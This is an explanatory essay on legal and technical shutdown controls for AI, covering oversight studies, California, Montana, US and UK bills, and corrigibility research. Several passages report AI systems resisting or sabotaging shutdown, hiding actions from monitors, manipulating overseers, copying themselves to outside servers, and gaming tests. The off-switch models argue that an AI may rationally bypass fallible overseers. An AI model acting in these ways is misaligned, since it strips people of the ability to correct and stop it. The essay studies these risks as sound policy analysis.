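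These overseers had an almost impossible task, because recommending either of two equally good applicants is defensible and the bias becomes visible only across many decisions. An auditor who compared a few hundred recommendations could find it easily. For this kind of error, the duty to monitor and suspend a system is likely to work better than the power to override a single output.

Medical images are a fairer test, because each one has a correct answer that an expert might see. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms while seeing suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The last column below applies the radiologists' success rates to those 40 images.

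| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Expected correct ratings out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 24.7 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 25.7 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 28.5 |

Experience helped, which supports the Act's requirement that overseers be competent. But even the most experienced radiologists barely improved on the AI's suggestions, which were right on 28 of the 40 images. They corrected between five and six of the AI's 12 errors but misrated about five images on which it was right. The less experienced groups would have done better by accepting every suggestion.

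The experiment doesn't show that hospitals should remove the radiologist, because it counts all corrections equally, even though a rating that is off by one category may do no harm and catching one missed cancer could save a life. The AI was also simulated and made far more errors than a hospital should tolerate. Still, the experiment shows why regulators need to count the correct outputs that people spoil as well as the errors they catch. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports a study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved decisions, but wrong advice led to worse decisions than no advice.

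AI agents carry out long tasks on their own, which gives a person more work to check. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing coding agents. The participants ran tests and inspected the output but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. A regulator who recorded only overseers' activity and confidence would have missed the problem.

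Overseers can be useful even if they catch only a few mistakes. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports on three X-ray experiments that a person and a team of AI agents ran together, in which the person detected 12, 12 and 26 percent of the agents' recorded errors. These figures cover only errors that somebody caught. The agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the person tended to notice results that made no scientific sense, so a second kind of checker seems valuable. But the person also introduced errors, and in one experiment told the team that it had collected no data when the files were already on disk.

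*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that experiments on oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks, and that research on how people oversee AI in ordinary work is only beginning. This weakens the evidence in general, since real overseers may take more care than participants in experiments because mistakes have consequences, or less because they have been doing the job for months.

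Regulators could test them, as Green recommends. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes a range of methods, from checklists to trials in which overseers monitor a system for a set period while researchers record which errors the overseers detect and whether they override the system correctly. Such trials need time and expertise, so it would make sense to reserve them for the most dangerous uses. Checklists need less of both, but Knight passed a compliance review that was much like one.

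### California's SB 1047 and the full shutdown

In August 2024, California's legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which would have required a shutdown capability for the most powerful AI models. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before starting to train one, a developer would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". That meant halting the training, as well as the model and all its derivatives, such as modified copies, if the developer controlled them.

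The bill addressed two problems that the trading and robotaxi failures had exposed. Developers would have had to describe in detail the conditions under which they would order a shutdown, guidance that Knight's staff lacked. They would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. However, the bill did not define "promptly" or require developers to practise shutdowns. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026, but could have approved an untested procedure.

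Supporters of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, objected that a developer cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. A duty to stop every copy would in effect have banned publishing the parameters. The final bill therefore limited the full shutdown requirement to models "controlled by a developer", which left downloaded copies exempt.

Publishing a model would still have been legally risky. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent derivatives, including copies they did not control, from causing mass casualties or comparable harm. Before releasing a model, they would have had to consider what strangers might do after removing its safeguards. This duty of care would have been a serious burden on open-weight developers even without a shutdown requirement.

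The bill gave a second shutdown capability to companies that rent out large computing clusters. If a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the company had to be able to shut down the machines on which that customer trained or ran models. The smallest cluster in the definition could perform 10²⁰ operations a second, so reaching the training threshold would take it at least

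*10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 12 days.*

This control might have reached a downloaded copy on a rented cluster, but not one on a private machine.

Enforcement would have been uneven. The Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used for training, but only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For most covered models, that cap would have been at least $10 million. Before any such harm or threat, the state could have asked a court to order a developer to build the missing capability. A cluster company would have faced at most $50,000 for a first violation, which is unlikely to deter a firm that rents out machines worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

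### The veto and what survived in SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He said that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill did not consider whether a model was used in a risky setting. He also wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

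Newsom's objection is close to a charge of safety theater, but it concerns which models the bill covered, not whether a shutdown would work. His message mentions neither the shutdown capability nor open-weight models. His argument is also incomplete, because a control on the largest models can lower risk even if smaller ones remain uncovered, and he offered no evidence that false confidence would cancel out that benefit. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that the bill would have required firms to be able to turn off models they directly control, so readers could at least learn the requirement's limits.

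Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of the most advanced AI. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), keeps the reporting requirements but drops the duty to be able to stop a model.

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
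|---|---|---|
| Size of model | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Shutdown capability | Required before training starts | Not required |
| Safety plan | States when the developer would shut the model down | Describes how a large developer identifies and responds to critical incidents |
| Outside review | Annual audit from 2026 | A large developer describes how it uses outside assessors |
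| Reporting an incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Rented computing clusters | Owner must be able to shut them down | No such duty |

Newsom thus accepted the computing threshold he had criticised. SB 53 applies its main duties to an even narrower group, developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Model size cannot have been his only concern, and he probably found a threshold easier to accept in a law that mostly required disclosure.

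Legislators still worried about control. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user." Developers must report to the state any loss of control that causes death or injury, but the law does not require them to prepare a way to end such an event.

A shutdown procedure can still become binding through a developer's own safety framework. Large developers must publish a framework and comply with it, so a company that promises in its framework to maintain a shutdown capability has to do so. The company can withdraw the promise if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

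The reports may eventually help legislators decide whether to require more. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised information each year about the critical incidents it reviews. That would begin to show how often dangerous events occur, one of the numbers missing from the debate over SB 1047. To judge a shutdown requirement, the state would also need to know how long each event lasted and whether the developer stopped the model.

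### Montana removes its shutdown requirement

Montana considered a shutdown requirement for AI that controls critical infrastructure. As introduced in January 2025, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) required whoever deployed such a system to be able to disable its control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". Deployers also had to test a plan for running the facility without the AI and review that plan every year.

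This design was better than California's in one respect, because a tested fallback would have directly addressed the loss of skill that Bainbridge warned about. Switching off the software that runs a water plant does little good if nobody remembers how to run the plant by hand.

The bill's sponsor, Daniel Zolnikov, requested an amendment that replaced the shutdown requirement with a requirement for a risk management policy, and the governor signed the bill on April 16, 2025. Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), a deployer must write a reasonable policy after deploying the system and consider a recognised standard, such as the federal government's framework for managing AI risk. A plan prepared under federal requirements is enough. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* describes the change as softening the original bill.

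The Act requires neither a shutdown procedure nor regular drills, though a good policy might well include both. In January 2026, the Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still listed the Act under its old description, as a law "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure". Readers of the tracker could reasonably have believed that Montana had a protection its legislators had removed.

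## 2015–2026: whether an AI system would leave its off switch working

Knight Capital's faulty trading router could not stop staff from disconnecting it. A more capable AI system might be able to interfere with its own shutdown, and it may have a reason to if it is pursuing a goal.

An AI system could have a reason to resist being switched off without any fear of death. A robot told to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so a plan that keeps it running is more likely to succeed. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell's version: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The same holds for many other goals.

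Thornley, a philosopher, contrasts MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, with an imaginary agent called Robot. MuZero does not know that people could switch it off and could not prevent it, so whether it stops depends only on what people want. Robot knows about its off switch and can disable it, so whether it stops also depends on what Robot wants. (Words like "want" and "prefer" are shorthand here for how a system acts, and imply nothing about feelings.)

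This argument shows that a system might have a reason to resist shutdown, not that it will resist. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an AI system may have several goals, including respect for people's wishes. Staying on could help with one goal and set back another. Whether resisting would serve the system's goals overall depends on how it weighs them, and the argument doesn't establish that.

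### Corrigibility and why simple fixes failed

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked whether designers could remove an AI system's reason to resist being switched off. They call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. Such a system lets them alter it or switch it off, does not deceive them, repairs or reports broken safety measures, and gives any new systems it builds these same properties.

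They focused on a small part of this, the shutdown problem. The task is to design an agent that stops when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, builds only agents that also obey the button, and otherwise does its job well. They used the button as a simplified model of correction in general, and did not expect anyone to install their designs in a real machine.

Rewarding the agent for stopping is an obvious fix, but the reward is hard to set. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent expects to earn 100 points by carrying on, and that its programmers will press the button with probability one half. The agent can block the button or make sure that someone presses it, but loses 1 point for doing either.

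| Reward for stopping | Expected points if it leaves the button alone | If it blocks the button | If it gets the button pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 99 | −1 |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| 200 | 150 | 99 | 199 |

The agent blocks the button if the reward for being switched off is too small, and gets itself switched off, perhaps by doing something alarming, if the reward is too large. Only a reward close to 100 points works, and it stops working when the agent's prospects change. For example, if the agent comes to expect 120 points from carrying on, leaving the button alone is worth 110 points and blocking it is worth 119, so the agent blocks it.

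Designers could instead penalise the agent for deceiving people or blocking the button. Soares and colleagues thought this would only lead the agent to look for methods that the definition of deception missed. They compared the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread.

A more sophisticated fix, utility indifference, continually adjusts the reward so that when someone presses the button, the agent receives exactly what it would have expected without the press. The agent then has no reason to give up even a little reward to block the button, but Soares and colleagues found two other problems.

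An indifferent agent has no incentive to ensure that the machines it builds can be stopped. For example, an indifferent agent writing software to run heavy machinery on a building site will not make the machinery obey the shutdown button if doing so takes any extra effort, however dangerous the result.

An agent made indifferent to whether its button is pressed may also use the button to avoid bad news. Suppose the agent earns 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5 points from watching the coin. It could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the agent would expect 10 points when it is unpressed. Indifference guarantees the agent the same 10 points when the arm presses the button, so it builds the arm. An agent that could not reach its button might do something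 destructive after a disappointment so that people would press the button for it.

An agent that is willing to shut down still needs to know what stopping involves. Soares and colleagues ask whether an agent in charge of a building site should drop control of its machinery at once, which could endanger people nearby, or spend days dismantling what it has built. Baidu's cars in Wuhan posed a simpler version of this problem when they stopped on busy roads. Soares and colleagues concluded that the shutdown problem had no solution yet, and according to *Human Control* (2023), no algorithm developed in the following years met all of their criteria.

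### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that tries to do what is good for a person but is unsure what that is. The person's decision to switch it off therefore gives the robot useful information.

The robot is considering an action worth *U* to the person, where *U* may be positive or negative. It has three choices. It can bypass the person and act, which yields *U*. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can propose the action and wait, in which case the person either allows the action or switches the robot off.

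A rational person who knows *U* allows the action only when it does some good. Waiting therefore yields *U* when *U* is positive and 0 when it is not, which is written max(*U*, 0). If E stands for the average over everything the robot thinks possible, then

*E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).*

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of acting or switching off, whichever is higher. The inequality holds because max(*U*, 0) is never smaller than *U* or 0, so its average cannot be smaller than the average of either. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out to be good or bad.

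Suppose that the robot gives the action a 0.6 chance of being worth +10 and a 0.4 chance of being worth −12. Acting at once is worth

*0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2,*

while waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person blocks the action whenever it would do harm. The robot gains 4.8 by leaving its off switch alone.

People make mistakes, however. If the person makes the wrong decision at rate *e*, whichever kind of action the robot proposes, waiting is worth

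*0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 12 × e = 6 − 10.8e.*

This falls to 1.2 when *e* is about 0.44. Above that rate, the robot serves the person better by ignoring them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which people err less often when more is at stake, but reach a similar conclusion. For example, they say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not offer the child a big red off switch.

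The tolerable error rate depends heavily on how confident the robot is. The table keeps the values at +10 and −12 and varies only the probability the robot assigns to the good outcome.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a person who never errs | Error rate above which waiting is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.2 | 6 | 44% |
| 90% | 7.8 | 9 | 12% |
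| 99% | 9.78 | 9.9 | 1.2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

Real overseers are often less accurate than the lower rows of the table require. In the mammogram experiment, even the most experienced radiologists would have rated about 29 percent of the images wrongly. A system that was 90 percent confident and reasoned like the robot in the game would have bypassed them.

Designers can't solve this by making the system doubt everything. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows that a robot that is too certain has less reason to accept being switched off, while one that is too uncertain checks with people so often that it is of little use. The incentive to defer is also likely to weaken as systems improve, because a more accurate system has good reason to be confident.

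### When the system is wrong about what people want

The off-switch game assumes that the robot's doubts are well founded. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when programmers have made a mistake. In its example, there is a 10 percent chance that a sign error makes the system count a harm as a benefit. The system doesn't account for the error, and no order from the person can reveal it, because the system rates the harmful action as good whatever the person seems to want.

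In half of the faulty cases, the system's action costs the person 50 points. The error therefore costs

*0.1 × 0.5 × 50 = 2.5 points*

on average, while the most that the person can gain in any case is 2. Switching the system on is a losing bet whatever orders the person gives. Adding a shutdown command does not help if the system is free to weigh the command against its own calculations.

Carey then supposes that engineers hard-code the system to obey. The person can now order a safe action worth 1 point and shut the system down if it does something else. This approach yields 0.9 points on average. But if the system can avoid the situation in which the command works, the losses return.

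People need an off switch most when other safeguards have failed, so it should not depend on those safeguards. Carey recommends a small, simple shutdown module, ideally with code that engineers can verify, that can override the rest of the system. The system should have no reason to remove or ignore the module, even if its goals contain serious mistakes. He thought it feasible to describe such a system but did not build one.

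*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) makes the related objection that the off-switch result applies only to a system already trying to serve a person's interests. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a system will try to do this, and a developer who could guarantee it would need an off switch much less.

### When each side sees different things

A system can have reason to bypass people even if it shares their goals exactly. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI assistant that has code for deleting some files. The code works properly on only one of two versions of the person's operating system. The person knows which version the computer runs, the assistant knows which version the code suits, and all four combinations are equally likely.

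| Computer runs | Code suits version 1 | Code suits version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, a person with version 1 should refuse, because the code would be worth −1 on average. A person with version 2 should agree, because it would be worth 2. The average result is 1. The assistant does better if it runs code for version 1 without asking, since the worst outcome is a harmless failure, and asks only about code for version 2. The average is then

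*(3 − 1 + 0 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75.*

An assistant that wants only what the person wants will therefore act without permission half the time. If it could tell the person which code it had, the person would approve only the two matching combinations, for an average of (3 + 5) ÷ 4 = 2, and always asking would be best again. Garber and colleagues prove that a system can always defer if it can pass on everything it has observed.

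This supports, up to a point, laws that require systems to give overseers good information. A system that has read a million lines of code cannot convey everything it found to someone with ten minutes to decide. Garber and colleagues also show that allowing limited communication, or giving the person somewhat more information, can mean that the system defers less under the best strategy.

### Thornley's theorems and his proposed remedy

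Thornley's theorems cover a wider range of agents than the off-switch game, including agents with no interest in serving anyone. He proves that, under conditions such as consistent preferences and the ability to think a step ahead, an agent that prefers to keep running will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed, and one that prefers to stop will try to get it pressed.

He then argues that useful agents will usually have such a preference. For example, an agent whose job is to discover facts might have a short or a long run and find between zero and five facts in either, which gives 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent is neutral between a short run with five facts and a long run with three, it must prefer a long run with four facts to the short run. For each short run, it can therefore be neutral about at most one long run. That makes at most six neutral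 pairs, and in the other 30 the agent has a preference about the length of its run.

According to the last theorem, an agent that gives up some progress now for more later, as any useful agent must, will in some cases also give up progress now to influence whether someone presses the button later. More patient agents will give up more progress to do this.

Thorstad objects that these preferences describe an agent that nobody has asked to stop. He compares it to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting off the street but drops it when told to. An urgent request to stop also suggests that continuing would be harmful, which gives a system that cares about harm a reason to stop. Thornley does assume that the agent is indifferent to tampering with the button in itself. He argues that engineers would struggle to train a reliable aversion to tampering because the concept is complicated.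 The agent would have to learn that it may avoid shutdown by satisfying its user but not by manipulating them.

Both arguments have some force. Thorstad shows that the theorems do not establish that resistance is likely, but a regulator who relied on a system's good intentions would need to check them, and nobody can yet do that reliably.

Thornley's own remedy, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), drops the condition that an agent can compare any two outcomes. Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent prefers five facts in an hour to four facts in an hour, but chooses at random between five facts in an hour and fifty in a day. It will not give up anything to turn the hour into a day, so it has no reason to resist shutdown, even if its goal is harmful. Training would reward the agent less for repeatedly choosing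 runs of the same length, without letting it see its earlier choices. Thornley offers this as a third line of defence, in case developers fail to make a system do what people want or to make it dislike resisting shutdown.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested the method on simple game-playing agents and on language models. Their online summary reports that, compared with ordinary training, it reduced the share of answers in which language models gave something up to influence shutdown by 5 to 20 percentage points. This is promising, but it does not guarantee that a system will leave its off switch working.

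Thorstad thinks Thornley's method sacrifices too much. In one of the games, an agent can collect more coins if it first extends the game. An agent trained with the method still chooses the short game about half the time, however many coins the long one offers. Developers may be reluctant to sell an assistant that is indifferent to whether it finishes a long job.

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. It would have no reason to resist, but Soares and colleagues had warned that such an agent might do harm to get people to shut it down. Goldstein and Robinson argue that designers can overcome this problem.

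### Tests on current models

Tests in 2025 and 2026 found that some models ignored or interfered with attempts to shut them down, usually while they had a task to finish. Early tests found high rates of this in a few models. Researchers at Google DeepMind responded by showing that clearer instructions removed the resistance in three leading models, Thorstad reports. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that seven recent models, which could check whether an order was genuine, failed to stop in only 0.8 to 3.6 percent of cases, depending on the kind of work.

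That answer suggests that much of the resistance came from confusion about which instruction took priority. It is less reassuring for emergencies, when people may give hurried or unclear orders. Biyani and colleagues also tested only what a model does after it receives an order, so their tests would miss a model that had prevented anyone from giving one.

Some models that nearly always obeyed genuine orders also obeyed many forged ones when they had no way to check where an order came from. If anyone can imitate a stop command, people can abuse it, much as activists have stopped driverless cars by putting traffic cones on them.

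### A switch that does not depend on the model

A law can require developers to train their models to accept shutdown, but a regulator could not confirm that the training had worked. A more useful law would require a switch that works whether or not the model cooperates. If a model runs on its developer's servers, staff should be able to use accounts and equipment that the model cannot change to stop those servers and disconnect them from the network. SB 1047 would have required something similar of companies that rent out computing clusters. Such a switch also avoids the loss of performance that worries Thorstad.

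The model's cooperation is still useful. An AI agent running machinery may be the quickest way to bring it to a safe state, and a sudden loss of power could leave a load hanging from a crane. A sensible rule would let operators request an orderly stop first, then force a stop if the system has not stopped within a fixed time.

The possibility of resistance also changes how a regulator should estimate *w*, the chance that a control works when someone uses it. A brake that passes its tests will probably work on the road, because the car won't act to defeat it. A shutdown drill with a cooperative model is much weaker evidence, because the model might resist a real shutdown. Whichever incidents a bill covers, testers should have the same access to the developer's systems as the model and try to keep it running while staff try to stop it.

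An independent switch does not help, however, if nobody knows to use it. Thornley suggests that an agent might resist by hiding its bad behaviour or by manipulating its overseers with promises or threats. The switch would still work, but someone would be less likely to notice the danger and act in time. Overseers therefore need evidence that does not come only from the model, such as records of its actions that it cannot edit.

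## 2026: the shutdown bills in Washington and London

In 2026 legislators in the United States and Britain proposed laws that would require an off switch for AI and let a government minister order its use. Neither proposal had become law by early December.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the American bill in the House of Representatives on July 23 with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an AI agent built on its models had escaped an internal test and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The draft is dated July 13, so the sponsors probably began work before they knew of the incident.

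An episode in June better explains why they wanted a new power. The Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around one model's safeguards, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everybody. The department lifted the controls later that month. The government had in effect used a law meant for another purpose to shut down two commercial models, which the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu described as awkward. Anthropic could already cut off its users, so for that company the bill would mainly add a legal procedure.

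The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. California's vetoed SB 1047 had a similar threshold. The new bill also requires that the company offer the system to others and, together with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and annually after that. It would have to consider the burden on small businesses, the system's importance to national security and how the company releases the model's parameters. The updated definitions could therefore cover a rather different group of companies from the one the bill describes.

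Within the same 90 days, CISA would have to write rules requiring each covered company to be able to

- stop inference, the process by which a model produces its output;
- end users' access to the system;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk;
- shut the system down.

Suspending single accounts may prove the most useful of these because it disrupts less, so staff have less reason to hesitate. The European rule that lets a trading firm stop one faulty program while the others keep trading has the same advantage.

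CISA must also consider requiring graduated measures for when there is evidence of a credible risk. A company might first slow the system down or give it less computing power, then disable a capability, and suspend or shut down the whole system only if the risk was severe. It might also move an operation that depends on the system to a backup or an earlier version. Knight Capital's return to an earlier version made its losses worse, so a company would need to test that version first. CISA must take into account that any of these measures could disrupt critical infrastructure.

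These are good ideas, but the bill only requires CISA to consider them. The timetable is also odd, because the binding rules are due after 90 days, while CISA's voluntary standards for shutting a system down are due after 180. Companies might have to build the capability before the government's advice on it is available.

### What counts as an incident

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act only after determining that a "covered incident" had already occurred. The bill lists four kinds, all of them outside structured testing:

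- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

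Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in Lieu's announcement that the bill would let officials step in if a system already in use posed "a credible risk of catastrophic harm". That description fits the graduated measures that CISA may ask companies to prepare, but the government can issue its own order only after an incident. Three of the four kinds of incident require no harm.

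The definition of loss of control is probably too broad. Suppose that a coding agent, asked to repair a program, alters the tests so that the program appears to work. Under a literal reading of the definition, the agent has pursued a goal its developer did not intend, and the company would have to report it. If companies reported every such case, officials could receive thousands of reports and overlook them, as Knight's staff overlooked 97 automated e-mails. More likely, each company would interpret the definition narrowly in its own way. CISA could not fix this by redefining an incident, because the bill lets it revise only the definitions of covered companies and systems.

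Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. California's SB 53 allows only 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. The emergency power might go unused for two weeks unless the Secretary learned of the danger from someone else.

### From the order to the courts

The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before determining that an incident has occurred. The order must be proportionate to the incident and may require any of the four actions that companies must be able to take. The company must then preserve the model's parameters and its operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order. After that, the department must verify compliance through an audit, inspection or other review and report to Congress.

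An emergency is late for a first check, but the bill does not require anyone to test a company's shutdown capability before one. The department could still investigate a company and demand documents, and CISA might try to write a test into its rules. A clause on technical defects further weakens the incentive to comply. A company that is in breach because of a defect commits no violation if it corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a fault found in a drill, but a company whose switch failed in a real emergency could apparently avoid a fine by repairing it within a month.

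A company that objects to an order has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and must obey in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to decide, and silence counts as a refusal. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

It makes sense to shut a system down first and argue later when every hour of delay could do harm. But a mistaken order harms companies and users. A company that petitioned at the last moment could wait a week to be refused, and the bill sets no deadline for the court, no end date for the order and no conditions for restarting the system. A hospital or power company that relied on the system could be without it for months.

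The fines are up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for violating the provisions on emergency orders. The smallest company the bill covers earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so either fine would hurt. For a much larger company, defying a shutdown order could cost less than obeying it. The two cost the same at an annual revenue of

*$20 million × 365 = $7.3 billion.*

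Above that figure, the company would lose more in sales each day by shutting the system down than it would pay in fines for refusing. However, a shutdown would save the cost of running the system, and refusing would damage the company's reputation. The Attorney General could also sue, and executives would find a judge's order much harder to treat as a business expense than a fine.

Freedom of information laws would not apply to the nonpublic information that companies submit, which might make companies more candid. But outsiders would learn little about how often incidents happen, because this bill does not require an annual anonymised summary like the one California must publish under SB 53.

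### What the American supporters argue

The organisations that endorsed the bill are all advocacy groups, not AI developers. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, argued that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", because developers who can stop their agents will win customers in higher-stakes markets. If he is right, the leading developers already have a commercial reason to build a good shutdown switch, and the requirement matters mostly for companies that cut corners.

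Carson also compared the bill to a driver with "both hands firmly on the wheel—and a foot ready at the brake". Uber gave its test operators much the same instruction before the Tempe crash. The bill would require a way to shut the system down, but not that anyone be on duty to watch the system and use it.

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI made the narrower point that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems. Roll Call quoted him as saying that the bill closes this gap. The bill would create a legal duty, but a guarantee would also require some proof that the switch works.

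Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute believes part of the danger is that a system may resist shutdown. He pointed to controlled tests in which models tried to disable their oversight and to copy themselves to outside servers to avoid being shut down. This is a good argument for a switch that does not depend on the model's cooperation. The bill requires a "technical capability" but does not specify that it must work against a system that resists, so CISA would have to add that requirement.

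Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, called the bill a step in the right direction and said the risk of extinction from superintelligent AI would need more work. Moran, who sounded much less alarmed, said AI should keep advancing and people should keep the ability to control what they build. A bill that appeals to both men has a better chance of passing, partly because it leaves open how dangerous AI will become.

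Lieu's office also cited a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. Many of them would presumably assume that a law called the AI Kill Switch Act had given them one. If the switches did not work, the name would add to a false sense of security.

### The end of the congressional session

The bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). In September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that Kennedy had his own kill switch bill, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and Josh Hawley had a safety bill, but that senators expected none of these proposals to advance. A day later, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’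 AI safety window is closing* that Congress had essentially lost its chance to act before the midterm elections, although a few senators were still trying.

On November 9, Lieu told Bloomberg Government that his "common sense idea" could pass in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November elections and the start of the new Congress in January. On November 18, House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, and from January they will control the House. If the bill doesn't pass by then, Lieu will have to reintroduce it, but he will have more influence over what the House debates.

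Lieu also has to compete with the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, a broader bill on the oversight of advanced AI from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Lieu accepts that federal rules may displace some state laws but would reject a bill that stopped states from going further than the federal standard. On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would keep the more protective state laws and displace only weaker ones. The text had not appeared by the end of the month.

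Shutdown capabilities are not among the three subjects closed to the states, at least according to Broadband Breakfast, so the two bills do not directly conflict. They could work well together, because the AI Kill Switch Act lacks an outside audit before an emergency. Lieu is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

### The British amendments

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tried to add a shutdown power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which strengthens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres. His amendment, NC12, appears in UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026). Eleven other MPs from several parties signed it, including George Freeman, a former Conservative science minister, and John McDonnell of Labour. ControlAI says in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*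 that it worked on the amendment with Sobel.

The House of Commons had not considered the amendment by June 3. After the bill reached the House of Lords, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, and Baroness Kidron, an independent, proposed a revised version, printed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). Sobel's clause put duties only on data centres, but the revised version also covers "AI providers", meaning anyone who makes an AI system available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom or to essential services there.

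Both versions would only let ministers create the power later through regulations, so a government that disliked the idea could choose not to use the clause. The table compares the American bill with the regulations envisaged in the Lords version.

| Subject | AI Kill Switch Act | Lords version of the British clause |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | A Secretary of State |
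| Who must obey | Companies above the cost and revenue thresholds | Data centres and AI providers |
| Grounds | A covered incident has occurred | Reasonable grounds to believe that AI has helped to compromise important computer systems and that this poses a catastrophic risk |
| Drills before an emergency | Not required | Regular exercises |
| Report to legislators | No deadline | Within seven days, followed by a debate in each House |
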